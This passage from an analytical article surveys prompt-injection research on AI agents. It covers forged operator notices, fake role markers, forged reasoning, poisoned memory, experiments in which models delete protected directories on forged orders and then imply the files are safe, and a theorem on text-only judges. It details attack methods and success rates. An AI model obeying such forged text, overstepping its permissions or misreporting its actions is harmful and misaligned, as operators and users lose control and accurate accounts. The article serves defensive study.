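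Approval prompts offered little protection. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click an element without specifying which one. The coding agents asked before running a command or merging a change, but the reasoning they displayed already contained the error, such as the claim that a maintainer had recommended the command. A user could catch the forgery by checking GitHub directly, but would then be doing the work the agent was supposed to do.

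Choi and colleagues measured success rates separately, in simulations. When six models answered questions about JSON records, they returned the attacker's data in 31–43% of cases. The range was 33–100% for descriptions of web pages. Of 108 such attacks in a version of AgentDojo with GPT-5.2 as the agent, 49% succeeded. Of seven types of defence, only a strict form of data-flow tracking, which records where each value came from and limits its use, stopped them all. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

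Pinning doesn't help here because the agent doesn't have to break the rule. "Apply only fixes from maintainers" can stay in the context word for word, and the agent can follow it, while the forgery falsely presents a fix as coming from a maintainer. An office assistant that may email only colleagues would have the same weakness if a forged directory entry listed an outside lawyer as a colleague.

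### The agent's own earlier reasoning

An agent's context also contains its own earlier reasoning, which it normally has reason to trust. Injected text can imitate this reasoning and present a conclusion, such as that a script is safe, as one the agent has already reached. A pinned rule specifies what the agent may do but doesn't record what it has checked.

Ye and colleagues found that such forgeries work because of their style. Chang and colleagues added a short expression of agreement inside forged reasoning markers. On InjecAgent, this raised the marker attack's success rate from 57% to 69% for GLM-4.5, but by less than three percentage points for Qwen3 and GPT-OSS.

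Dabirsiaghi found that the attack was much harder when the agent had already done a genuine check. In each test conversation, the agent had inspected a suspicious script and refused to run it. The attacker's document then added forged reasoning that the script was safe, and some versions also added a false user approval and a false test result. After compaction, the agent ran the script in only one of 30 trials. Some summaries included a note that nothing in the conversation supported the claimed checks.

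Dabirsiaghi concludes that reasoning is harder to forge than a user's approval, because a summariser can compare a claimed check with the tool results but has nothing to compare an approval with. The experiment doesn't isolate that difference. A forged approval on its own also failed in all ten runs, so the agent's real refusal may have been enough to stop either forgery. No version included forged reasoning without a genuine check to contradict it.

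Long-term memory removes much of the information needed for such a comparison. Dash and colleagues planted false precedents, which are invented records of tasks the agent had supposedly completed successfully. OpenClaw stored 32% of them, and 12% of those stored influenced a later session, or about 4% of all attempts. Hermes stored 73%, and 35% of those influenced a later session, or about 26% of all attempts.

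### Orders and false beliefs

Some of these forgeries give the agent a command, like an error message that tells it to send an email. Others, like the false notice in the office example, only change what the agent treats as true, such as whether the user has approved a command or a maintainer wrote a comment. The same copied signal can be used for both purposes, since a forged user message can contain a command or a standing approval.

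Current defences seem to handle injected instructions better than forged data. In Choi and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5.2 followed 0.2% of 935 ordinary injected instructions, compared with the 49% success rate for forged data. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that looks for injected text, flagged about a third of the instructions and none of the forged data. The gap may be partly because the instructions came from an established benchmark, while the data attack was new.

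Dash and colleagues found a similar though smaller gap for attacks on memory. PromptArmor, a defence that uses a large language model to detect attacks, caught 84% of those with explicit commands or other recognisable patterns and 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records.

The rates in the table below don't support a ranking of the six kinds. They come from different models and tasks, and they count different outcomes, including forbidden tool calls, wrong answers and false entries in a summary or memory.

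| Kind | Where it enters | What it imitates | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Emails, web pages, documents | A decision or earlier approval by someone in charge | 17% violations of a pinned rule (Chen); 87–91% approval of a code change by small models (Liu and colleagues) |
| Planted policy | Documents that the agent saves to memory | Established procedure | 8% stored by OpenClaw and 65% by Hermes; 6% and 42% of those had a later effect (Dash and colleagues) |
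| Role marker | Tool outputs | The start of a system or user message | 46% on InjecAgent and 32% on AgentDojo (Chang and colleagues) |
| Speaker label before compaction | Files and web pages | A line typed by the user | 87–100% recorded as the user's on five harnesses, 0% on four (Dabirsiaghi) |
| Error message | Tool outputs | A recovery step that the software requires | 23–67% across all versions, by model; 0% in Gemini CLI and Codex (Patel and Pai) |
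| Authorship or completed check | Comments, emails, code descriptions | Data supplied by a service or the harness | 49% with GPT-5.2 (Choi and colleagues) |
| Agent's own reasoning or past work | Documents, tool outputs, memory | A conclusion or success of the agent's own | 1 of 30 runs against a genuine refusal (Dabirsiaghi); 32% and 73% of false precedents stored (Dash and colleagues) |

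## How often models act on a false claim of authority

Chen's 17% comes from three models and one form of notice, so it can't show how common the problem is. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested false notices on many more models and varied the wording, the agent's instructions and the rule for counting a failure. The failure rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and fairly small choices in the experiments account for much of the difference.

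Every figure in the study comes from Leong, a single independent researcher who has released no data or code, and no one else has replicated the work. Leong reached the commercial models through an institutional gateway, which returns a model's name but doesn't prove which version produced the reply. Leong chose the models by availability, so an average over them is not an industry average. The October 2026 version withdraws several headline claims of the first version, which may still circulate.

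### One forged notice on 45 models

The agent in the main experiment manages files. It has a tool that deletes everything in a directory and a system prompt instructing it to consult its memory before acting. The memory contains an instruction to preserve the project directory and a forged order, with an official-looking header, to delete it. The system prompt doesn't forbid deletion, so the model has to choose between the two records. A trial counts as a deletion if the model produces a well-formed call to the tool. The call goes to a simulated backend, so it deletes no real files.

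Leong sent the same forged notice to every model at least 150 times. Fifteen of the 45 models deleted the directory every time, and 22 never did.

| Developer | Models measured | Deleted in 98–100% of trials | In between | Never deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Google | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
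| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Thirteen models never deleted anything when the order came without the forged header, but deleted in at least 99% of trials when the same order included it. Other models sometimes deleted even without the header. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 62% of trials and GPT-5.1 in 36%, and both reached 100% with it.

Newer models usually deleted less often. Google's Gemini 2.5 models all deleted every time, while its Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models never did. OpenAI's GPT-5 never deleted, but the later GPT-5.4 always did, and the three GPT-5.6 models ranged from 0% to 10%. DeepSeek's 0% deletion rate is uninformative because the model made no tool calls with or without the header.

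A rate of zero also applies only to the notice tested. GPT-5.5 ignored the formal, urgent version in every trial but obeyed a calm maintenance announcement in 81% of trials. It obeyed a plain request with no claim of authority about as often (84%). The model seems to have learned to reject the formal notice's style, which an attacker can easily change.

Anthropic's models made no deletions in more than 2,400 trials with explicit claims of authority. But when the order to delete looked like one ordinary item in a list of routine tasks, with no conspicuous claim to reject, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried it out in 69% of trials.

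### The same trials can give 1%, 13% or 20%

To test how much the results depended on wording, Leong wrote 50 new notices and ran each one ten times on each of 29 models. Excluding failed calls, this gave 14,294 trials. None of the notices named a directory, so the model had to choose what to delete. Models that deleted something usually chose the whole workspace, which contained the project directory that the preservation record protected.

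The table gives the results of counting the same trials in three ways. The averages weight each model equally, so they differ slightly from what you get by dividing the total trial counts.

| What counts as a deletion | Trials | Average over 29 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call that names the protected directory | 164 | 1.21% | 0.5–2.1% |
| A call that names it or a directory containing it | 1,823 | 12.9% | 6.6–20.1% |
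| Any call to the deletion tool | 2,851 | 20.2% | 11.4–29.9% |

Leong fixed the narrowest rule before collecting the data and chose the middle one afterwards. The middle rule still seems the better measure, even though choosing a rule afterwards lets a researcher pick whichever gives the more striking result. Deleting a folder normally removes everything in it, but the narrow rule counted an agent that wiped the whole workspace as having held back. GPT-4.1-mini scores 0% under the narrow rule and 41% under the middle one.

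The agents' own messages support this reading. Leong had two AI judges read the cases that only the middle rule counts. In 94% of them, the agent reported that it had deleted the workspace, a parent directory or all the files. In 62%, it reported a deletion and said or implied that the protected directory was safe, which could have misled a user. But the backend was simulated, and Leong never specified whether the tool would delete subfolders, so 12.9% is a rate of dangerous calls, not of observed damage.

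The models also varied widely around the average. Under the middle rule, eight of the 29 never deleted, while GPT-4o-mini deleted in 80% of trials.

### New notices and a stricter policy

The rate was much lower in a separate test, in which Leong ran 50 new notices written by GPT-5.1 on 15 models whose system prompt gave read-only access and explicitly forbade deletion. The models called the deletion tool in 132 of 7,500 trials, or 1.76%. Twelve models never called it, and GPT-4.1-mini made 120 of the 132 calls. Leong set the models, notices and analysis in advance, and departed from that plan only to repeat 500 trials with GPT-5.5 because the original calls had failed.

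The explicit ban and the new notices had been introduced together, so a smaller experiment varied them separately. With the original notice, o4-mini deleted in 96% of trials when the system prompt was permissive and in 40.5% when it forbade deletion. With the new notices, it never deleted under either prompt. For this model, the ban reduced deletions, but the new notices were also much less effective. Three of the other four models deleted too rarely to separate the two effects.

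The layout of the conversation also mattered. In the 1.76% test, the prompt ended with the tool output containing the false notice. Leong compared this with a layout that ended with a user message, using the same 50 notices. With the user message last, the deletion rate rose from 19% to 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and fell from 29% to 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. Gemini 3 Flash Preview never deleted in the original layout, but it also made none of 50 properly authorised deletions, so its zero rate is not evidence that it resists forgery.

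Rates can also vary between runs of the same test. Providers run several backend configurations under one model name, and some responses include a code that identifies the configuration used. Under the same system prompt and type of notice, GPT-4.1 performed the deletion in 1 of 126 trials on one configuration and 16 of 74 on another. An operator's single test of a model may therefore not reflect its rate on other configurations or at other times.

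### Requests that claim no authority

All these rates count deletions that followed a false claim of authority, but the claim may not have caused them. Leong checked this on ten models with a simpler task that had no preservation record and no ban on deletion. The system prompt told the agent to follow the most authoritative instructions. The agent's memory held a forged notice in some trials and a casual message from a colleague in others. The colleague claimed no rank or urgency and asked for the deletion, saying the directory contained only old scratch files.

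Eight of the ten models acted on the casual message in all 150 trials, o3 in 132 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 71. Four models also acted on the forged notice every time. The other six acted on it in 0 to 40 trials, less often than on the casual message. Those six seem to have treated the style of the forged notice as a warning sign.

The comparison is imperfect because the colleague gave a reason while the forged notice relied on urgency and rank, and Leong ran the two tests three days apart. Still, it shows that a high deletion rate can reflect a general tendency to act on whatever is in memory. GPT-4.1-mini called the deletion tool in 84 of 150 trials even after a maintenance note that contained no request.

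Since nothing forbade the deletion in this task, a model that followed the polite request broke no rule. The office assistant does have a rule, and another of Leong's tests comes closer to its situation. The system prompt gave the agent read-only access, the user asked for a deletion, and only the record in memory varied. Three models each had 50 trials with each kind of record:

- With a record claiming that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the models deleted in 53 of 150 trials.
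- With an equally long practical reason for the deletion, they never deleted.
- With a record forbidding deletion, or no record at all, they never deleted.

This has the same structure as the false notice about outside email, and a claim of permission worked when a good reason did not. But GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 deletions, GPT-5.1 made three and GPT-5.5 made none, so the result mainly describes one older model.

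The test results are consistent with each other if a claim of authority matters mostly when a rule or record opposes the requested action. In the 45-model experiment, the forged header conflicted with a recorded instruction to keep the files, and it decided the outcome for thirteen models. When no rule or record opposed the action, a casual request was enough. Because a pinned rule does oppose the action, experiments in which nothing forbids it can't measure how well a false notice defeats pinning, even if their success rates are high.

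### Telling the model to check first

An operator could try to fix this by telling the model to look for forged claims before it acts. Leong tested that instruction on the same ten models in two wordings. The short one asked the model to look for fabricated claims of authority and report what it found. The long one listed the kinds of claim to look for, asked whether they seemed authentic or fabricated, and ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request.

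Of 3,000 responses to a forged notice, 509 included a deletion. Two AI judges agreed that the model had also expressed doubt about the notice in only 25 of those 509 (12 distinct texts after removing duplicates). Models that deleted had usually accepted the notice's claim. The first version of Leong's study seemed to show the opposite for GPT-4.1-mini, because a keyword search had counted responses as detecting a fabrication when the model had said that nothing looked fabricated.

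With the short version of the instruction, GPT-4.1-mini expressed doubt in 141 of 150 trials and deleted in 6. With the long version, it never expressed doubt and deleted every time. When Leong tested intermediate versions, deletions rose in steps as the instruction gained the longer list, the permission to proceed and the more balanced question. Seven of the ten models never deleted under either wording, including GPT-5.4, which had deleted in every trial without an instruction. So the check can prevent deletions, but an edit that seems harmless can make it fail.

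A model's expressed doubt is also poor evidence that it can recognise a forgery. Under the short wording, the judges found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised suspicions about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 101. A model this suspicious would probably reject the operator's real updates too.

Other researchers have found a wider gap between what a model recognises and what it does. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They examined 634 turns in which a reading of the model's internal state had correctly indicated an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. In Leong's study, 1% of the 2,508 responses in which the judges found doubt included a deletion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a model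 can fail to take defensive action without carrying out the attacker's order.

### How models represent who is speaking

These experiments record how models respond to a false notice, but not why. Ye and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' internal states. A model computes a long list of numbers for each token it processes, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to detect a particular property from those numbers.

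Training such a probe on ordinary conversations would not work, because it could learn each role's style instead of its marker. Ye and colleagues avoided this in three steps:

1. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in the markers of all five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning.
2. They trained a probe to identify the role from the model's internal state. The words were the same in every version, so only the effect of the markers could help it.
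3. They applied the probe to new text and read off a probability for each role.

The score for the user role, which they call Userness, is

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

where hₜ is the model's internal state at token t. The scores for the other roles work the same way.

A probe that had learned only from markers also responded to a text's style, which suggests that the model represents the two in much the same way. In four open models and 200 real conversations, users' messages inside tool markers scored 76–88% as user and never more than 20% as tool. If markers determined how a model represents a text, those messages should score near 0% as user and near 100% as tool. Similarly, in a short conversation about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% when everything carried user markers.

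Ye and colleagues then connected these scores to behaviour. They asked an agent to summarise a web page that hid a command to upload a secret file. The plain command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most models, and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With forged reasoning added, it succeeded in 56–70%. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, they rewrote the forged reasoning to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the text's average score as reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. Absurd justifications in the forged reasoning worked about as well as plausible ones.

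Ye and colleagues found that their probes scored text lower as system text the further into the prompt it appeared, and adding system markers made no difference. If this holds more widely, a harness that restores a pinned rule late in the prompt can't rely on a system label to make the model treat it as an instruction from the operator. The study did not test a pinned rule, and its probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

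Leong's probes show that four open models hold information about the format of text, which is compatible with the finding by Ye and colleagues that style outweighs format. The probes identified whether text carried the format of a system message, a user message, a retrieved document or a memory record with 97.5–100% accuracy. The format markers are part of the input, so it is unsurprising that a probe can find traces of them. Accuracy was already almost perfect at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, and it fell to chance when Leong removed the markers.

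Leong also tested whether the models represent where a text came from, independently of how it looks. The experiment kept the role markers constant and varied the stated source and the grammatical form separately. The probe distinguished a user from a retrieved document almost perfectly, but it did equally well at distinguishing two phrasings attributed to the same source. When the grammatical form changed, it performed at or below chance. The probe had probably learned the wording of the attribution. The results triggered a stopping rule Leong had set in advance, so the test neither establishes nor rules out such a representation.

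The same caution applies to claims about what a model "perceives". Ye and colleagues have the better design for showing that style and markers overlap, because their probe was not trained on examples labelled by style. Their evidence that this overlap causes attacks to succeed is weaker, because they changed the text of the attack, and a rewritten text might also persuade a model less for reasons unrelated to roles. Leong tried to change the internal state directly, by adding the direction associated with a text's source, but the models still mentioned the deletion tool in all 1,895 trials. This failure is weak evidence either way, because in the cases Leong examined more closely, the change affected the output no more than a random one did.

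Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, tested an adapted version of the role probe on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They measured how strongly 2,000 injections per model and 1,000 harmless prompts resembled system text inside the model. A randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 82% of the time on Qwen and 80% on Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. The figures for failed attacks were 63% and 76%. Successful attacks resembled system text more than failed ones did, as role confusion would predict, but the gap on Gemma was small. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's task identified successful attacks better, at 95% and 89%.

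### Attackers who can adapt

Most of Leong's notices were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adjust after each attempt. Public competitions measure this kind of attack better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% when the attacker talked to the agent directly.

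Posing as a new system prompt was among the most common strategies, and variants of it worked on every model and for every type of violation. Some replaced all of the agent's instructions, while others only added an exception to one rule, much like the notice that lifts the ban on outside email.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that covered only indirect injection, reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop from 27.1% in 2025 doesn't show that models improved, because the follow-up counted attempts instead of sessions and usually required the attack to stay hidden from the user as well as cause the harmful action.

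A skilled attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could succeed more often than the rates Dziemian and colleagues report. They call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to produce. That seems too strong, since the requirement to stay hidden excluded harmful attacks that left a trace in the agent's reply, and many attempts came from people with little experience.

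Successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. At a 0.5% success rate, about one attempt in 200 worked. A real attacker, though, might not learn which attempts had worked.

Neither competition included a model released in 2026, so their rates don't describe the agents that companies were deploying by late that year. Leong's 45-model experiment, which ended in August 2026, included some newer models. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and two of the GPT-5.6 models never obeyed the forged notice, and the third GPT-5.6 model obeyed it in 10% of trials. Those trials all used the same notice, without adapting it to each model. GPT-5.5 also never obeyed that notice, but a calmer wording later succeeded.

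## What a judge that sees only text can and cannot tell apart

Several of the newest models that Leong tested never obeyed the forged notice. But when a model has only the text to go on, the resemblance between forged and genuine updates limits how reliably it can reject every forgery and still follow the operator's real updates. A better model can't get past that limit, which Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) state as a theorem in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*.

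### The text-only bound

Fei and colleagues study authorizers, the components that decide which tool calls an agent may make for the current request. In some authorizers, a model writes the permissions from the text of the request. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to pay the rent to the account given in the landlord's latest notice. The authorizer must decide whether to permit a transfer to that account, but an attacker may have written the notice.

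The steps that lead from the text to this decision form a pipeline. Fei and colleagues call a pipeline text-only if its input contains no information beyond the text itself about who wrote which part. One example is a model that summarises a conversation, followed by a second that writes permissions from the summary. The definition doesn't limit how capable the models are.

The theorem compares two cases, one where a legitimate source wrote the notice and one where the attacker did. It uses these quantities:

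- P_L is the probability distribution of everything the pipeline reads when the source is legitimate. It gives each possible text a probability.
- P_A is the same distribution when the attacker wrote the notice.
- p_L and p_A are the probabilities, in those two cases, that the pipeline permits a transfer to the account in the notice.

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, take every text that is more likely under P_L than under P_A and add up the differences in probability. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text can occur under both. The theorem is

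p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

To prove it, let g(t) be the probability that the pipeline permits the transfer after it reads text t. The pipeline has nothing but the text, so g(t) is the same whoever wrote the notice. Therefore

p_L − p_A = Σₜ [P_L(t) − P_A(t)] · g(t)

Since g(t) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when g(t) is 1 for every text that is more likely under P_L and 0 for every other text. The sum then equals TV, which proves the theorem.

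A pipeline that followed this rule would reach the bound, so no tighter bound holds in general. But the rule requires knowing both distributions, and the attacker chooses one of them.

A corollary covers an attacker who copies the format of legitimate notices and the kind of values they contain, when the rest of the text doesn't depend on who wrote the notice. Then P_A equals P_L, TV is 0, and every text-only pipeline permits the forged account exactly as often as a genuine one. Checking for conflicts with older records doesn't help, because a landlord who has really changed banks and a fraudster posing as that landlord both send an account number that differs from last month's. A more cautious model would refuse both more often.

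### An example with policy updates

Fei and colleagues prove the theorem for values in records, such as account numbers and email addresses. They do not apply it to changes in an agent's policy, so applying it to the office assistant's false notice goes beyond their paper. This extension seems safe because the proof requires only that the decision depend on the text alone. For the office assistant, the decision is whether to treat the ban on outside email as lifted, instead of whether to permit a transfer to a given account.

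In a hypothetical case, the operator's genuine updates follow a house format 80% of the time, forged updates follow it 60% of the time, and nothing else differs between them. The house format is the only feature more common in genuine updates than in forged ones, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The table shows what a judge can achieve.

| Which updates the judge accepts | Genuine updates honoured | Forged updates admitted | Lowest forged rate under the bound |
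|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| All formatted and three quarters of unformatted | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| All formatted | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Half of formatted | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A judge that accepts only formatted updates reaches the bound, but it ignores one genuine update in five. To accept 95% of genuine updates, it must also accept three quarters of unformatted updates. That raises the share of genuine updates it accepts by 15 percentage points, and the share of forged updates by 30 points, to 90%.

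The bound alone would allow a rate as low as 75%, but no judge can achieve that here. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that, for any share of genuine updates a judge wants to honour, it admits the fewest forgeries by accepting texts in order of how much more likely they are to be genuine than forged. In this example, the judge would accept formatted updates first, which makes 90% the lowest achievable rate.

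A real attacker would not keep to 60%, because using the format 80% of the time would bring TV down to 0. An attacker who used it every time would get every forgery past a judge that accepts formatted updates. TV would then be 0.2 again, but only a defender who knew the attacker's habit could benefit, by having the judge accept only unformatted updates. The bound therefore describes the defender's best case, and a judge with a fixed rule can do much worse.

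### Whether pinning's failure is fundamental

Pinning reduced violations to zero in Chen's main experiment, but a false operator update raised them to 17%. Chen argues that the reason is fundamental, since a model cannot reliably distinguish the operator's real updates from imitations when both reach it as text in its context.

The bound supports this claim in some systems. Suppose the operator announces rule changes in shared documents that the agent reads, and outsiders can write similar documents. If an attacker can copy the announcements well, training cannot teach a model to follow the real ones and reject the copies.

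But a model can always refuse every update in its context, as in the last row of the table. The bound limits the difference between two rates, which is zero when both rates are zero. A model that refuses every update also ignores the genuine ones.

After Chen labelled the pinned rule as not overridable, a model could comply by refusing every notice, without knowing who wrote it. The bound therefore cannot explain the violations that remained in about 10% of runs.

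The bound is also trivial when the harness adds a role label that the attacker cannot write. In Codex, a genuine change of permissions arrives as a developer message, and text in a document cannot produce a real developer marker. If the model's input includes those markers, one precedes every genuine update and no false notice in a document. TV is then 1, so the theorem only guarantees that two percentages differ by at most 100 points. A short program could tell the two apart without error by reading the label, so a model that accepts the false notice has failed to use information in its input.

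Chen doesn't report the roles of the pinned rule and the false update, so the 17% could reflect either problem. The stress test therefore established only that three models sometimes made the wrong choice, and "fundamental" is too strong a word for that. Leong draws a narrower conclusion from a much larger set of tests. The attacker controls claims of authority inside untrusted text, but not the system prompt, the role labels that the host assigns, or checks outside the model. Leong's results show that models judge such claims unreliably, but not that an attacker can forge every sign of where a text came from.

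### Missing information and unreliable behaviour

The two problems need different remedies. A better model that reads the same text will not help if the information is missing, so someone has to add a signal that the attacker cannot write. When a model fails to use information in its input, better training or ordinary code that reads the label may help.

Experiments by Choi and colleagues show both problems. Some used JSON, a data format that encloses text in quotation marks. The tool puts a backslash before any quotation mark in a stranger's comment, so ordinary software can always find where the comment ends. Models still mistook part of the comment for a separate record in 31–43% of cases. GPT-5.2 did so 39% of the time even when the attacker replaced the quotation marks with dollar signs, which no JSON parser would accept. Across the six models, the rate fell to 12–20% when the forged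 fields did not form a complete record. The models seem to have responded to the text's overall resemblance to a record, even though its exact punctuation showed that it was not one.

Browser agents often receive a web page as a list of numbered buttons and other elements, and the software doesn't escape a stranger's text before adding it to the list. An attacker can therefore write a false button in exactly the right notation and give it the same number as a real one. In their web page tests, this worked in 33–100% of cases, depending on the model. The more resistant models may have used other clues, since the false buttons were not necessarily perfect imitations.

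Choi and colleagues then replaced the predictable numbers with random identifiers. Attack success fell to 0% for all six models when the attacker did not know the identifier, and returned to 60–100% when the attacker knew it. The identifier supplied the missing information only while it stayed secret.

A similar change to the JSON records, combined with an instruction to trust only fields with the random suffix, reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less. In this case, the rate stayed that low even when the attacker knew the suffix, so its secrecy was evidently not what mattered. This is consistent with a failure of behaviour, since the original JSON already contained enough information to tell the fields apart.

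Role confusion also looks like a failure of behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude from their probes that "the boundary does not exist in latent space" (the model's internal states), but their figures show that the markers had some effect, though much less than style. For three of the four models in their comparison, moving users' messages from user markers to tool markers raised the messages' score as tool text by about 6 to 13 percentage points. Leong's probes could also recover the format of a text almost perfectly, so information about the markers does reach the model's internal state.

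A system can also lose information about where text came from. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, five harnesses flattened the conversation before summarising it, which made a forged user line identical to a real one. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a similar loss when an agent rewrites a web page in its own words and the note then looks like the agent's own harmless memory. Louck calls this laundering and proposes that a trusted monitor record the origin of each item and carry that record over to anything derived from it.

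A later reader of the text cannot recover the lost information. Rewriting can reduce the total variation distance between genuine and forged text, but cannot increase it. A summariser that reads unlabelled text can flag a suspicious passage, but only by using clues already in the text.

Role labels identify the channel a text came through, not its author, so a genuine notice and a forged one carry the same tool label if the agent fetched them with the same tool. Fei and colleagues prove that their bound holds here even for an authorizer that knows for certain which words the user wrote. If the tenant types the landlord's account number, the authorizer can check the agent's payment against it. But if the tenant asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, proof of the tenant's words doesn't help, and the authorizer needs evidence about the source of the notice.

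### A broader claim of impossibility

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a more sweeping claim. They argue that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible inside any model that processes instructions and data together. Part of their argument is closely related to the text-only bound. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for guessing which is which is

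½ × (1 − TV)

In the invented example of policy updates, a judge that treats formatted updates as genuine misjudges 20% of genuine updates and 60% of forged ones, an average error rate of 40%.

The formula is standard, but it is harder to establish whether TV is below 1 inside a model that sees role markers. It is below 1 for single words, because a word such as "the" has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. The model's later internal states also reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume an overlap for those states.

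To support the assumption, Pant and colleagues measured how far the internal states for system prompts differed from those for users' messages in Llama 3.1 8B. The distance was 0.61 at the first layer, peaked at 0.91 and fell to 0.76 at the last. But two sets of states can be this close on their measure without overlapping, so these distances do not establish whether the assumption is true. They also assume that an attacker can copy special markers exactly, which is not true when the tokenizer turns typed markers into plain text.

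The rest of their proof concerns training. Developers can train a model on only finitely many versions of an attack, and correct responses to those do not guarantee correct responses to the rest. This is a good reason to doubt any claim of complete safety. They then conclude that the model must respond wrongly to some version, but this does not follow, because a model can respond correctly to every version without a guarantee that it will. In their own small test, two models refused all five kinds of attack, including an override from a fake administrator, although the attacks changed the wording of the refusals.

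Pant and colleagues exclude from the theorem any system that has a record of origin users cannot write to, or in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow. Even if the proof were sound, it would show impossibility only for models that have to judge for themselves.

### Why injected data is harder to spot than injected instructions

In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 followed 0.2% of the injected instructions but acted on 49% of the forged data. The text-only bound may explain the difference. Legitimate bank transactions almost never contain an instruction telling an assistant to send money. Such text therefore has almost no probability under P_L, TV is close to 1, and a model can learn to reject it while rejecting few legitimate records. A forged invoice with an account number, by contrast, looks just like other invoices. Fei and colleagues say that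 injected data, unlike an injected instruction, has a legitimate twin.

Their experiments with compaction fit this account. Two recent models flagged the injected instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. In a separate test, the permissions derived from the summaries named the attacker's account or address in 55 of 80 cases when the attacker had written plain data, and in 9 of 79 when the attacker had written an instruction.

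A checker that compares the agent's actions with the user's request has the same difficulty. Choi and colleagues tested one called AlignmentCheck, and it allowed 94 of 108 attacks that used forged data. In these attacks, the agent was still doing what the user had asked, but with values supplied by the attacker.

Part of the gap may also be due to training, since attacks with forged data are newer. More training could therefore improve the results for imperfect forgeries. When a forgery is perfect, the corollary implies that the model can reject it only by also rejecting genuine data.

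A false operator notice falls between these cases. It gives no order, but it concerns the agent's own permissions, which ordinary documents rarely mention. A forged notice can match genuine ones if the operator sometimes announces changes in documents that the agent reads. If the operator never does this, a model could reject every such notice without rejecting a genuine one.

The model would still have to apply that rule regardless of the notice's style, and GPT-5.5's resistance mostly disappeared when Leong replaced the formal notice with a calm one.

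## Defences that stay inside the context

The office assistant's operator cannot keep every forged notice out of the context, but can try to help the model reject them. They might put a warning around each document, add a secret code to the prompt, choose a model with better training, or have a second model review each email before it leaves. In all of these designs, a model that reads the attacker's text still makes the decision.

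Most of these defences add a signal about where text came from. They work only if the attacker can't write the same signal and the model reliably acts on it. Most published success rates are weak evidence that a defence meets these conditions, because they were measured against fixed attacks that predate the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the text after each failure.

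In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The attackers had ample computing power and, in some tests, could see the defence's own scores. The results therefore show whether a determined attacker can succeed, not how often ordinary attacks do. Such an attacker is plausible for a commercial assistant, since anyone who buys the same product can practise attacks on it.

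### Warnings and delimiters

The easiest defence to add is to label text from outside sources and tell the model not to obey it. Spotlighting, a method from 2024, separates trusted from untrusted text with delimiters and explains them to the model. A related method, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it.

Delimiters are often ordinary characters, so an attacker who learns them can write one that seems to end the untrusted block. The harness can prevent this by escaping those characters, but it can't stop the attacker from writing something convincing inside the block.

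Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Their adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

Prompt Sandwiching is also a poor fit for the office assistant. It is meant for cases where planted text distracts the model from what the user wants, but here the employee does want the draft sent to the lawyer, so repeating the request would only ask for the forbidden action again. Repeating the operator's rule makes more sense, but even Chen's labelled pin failed in about one run in ten.

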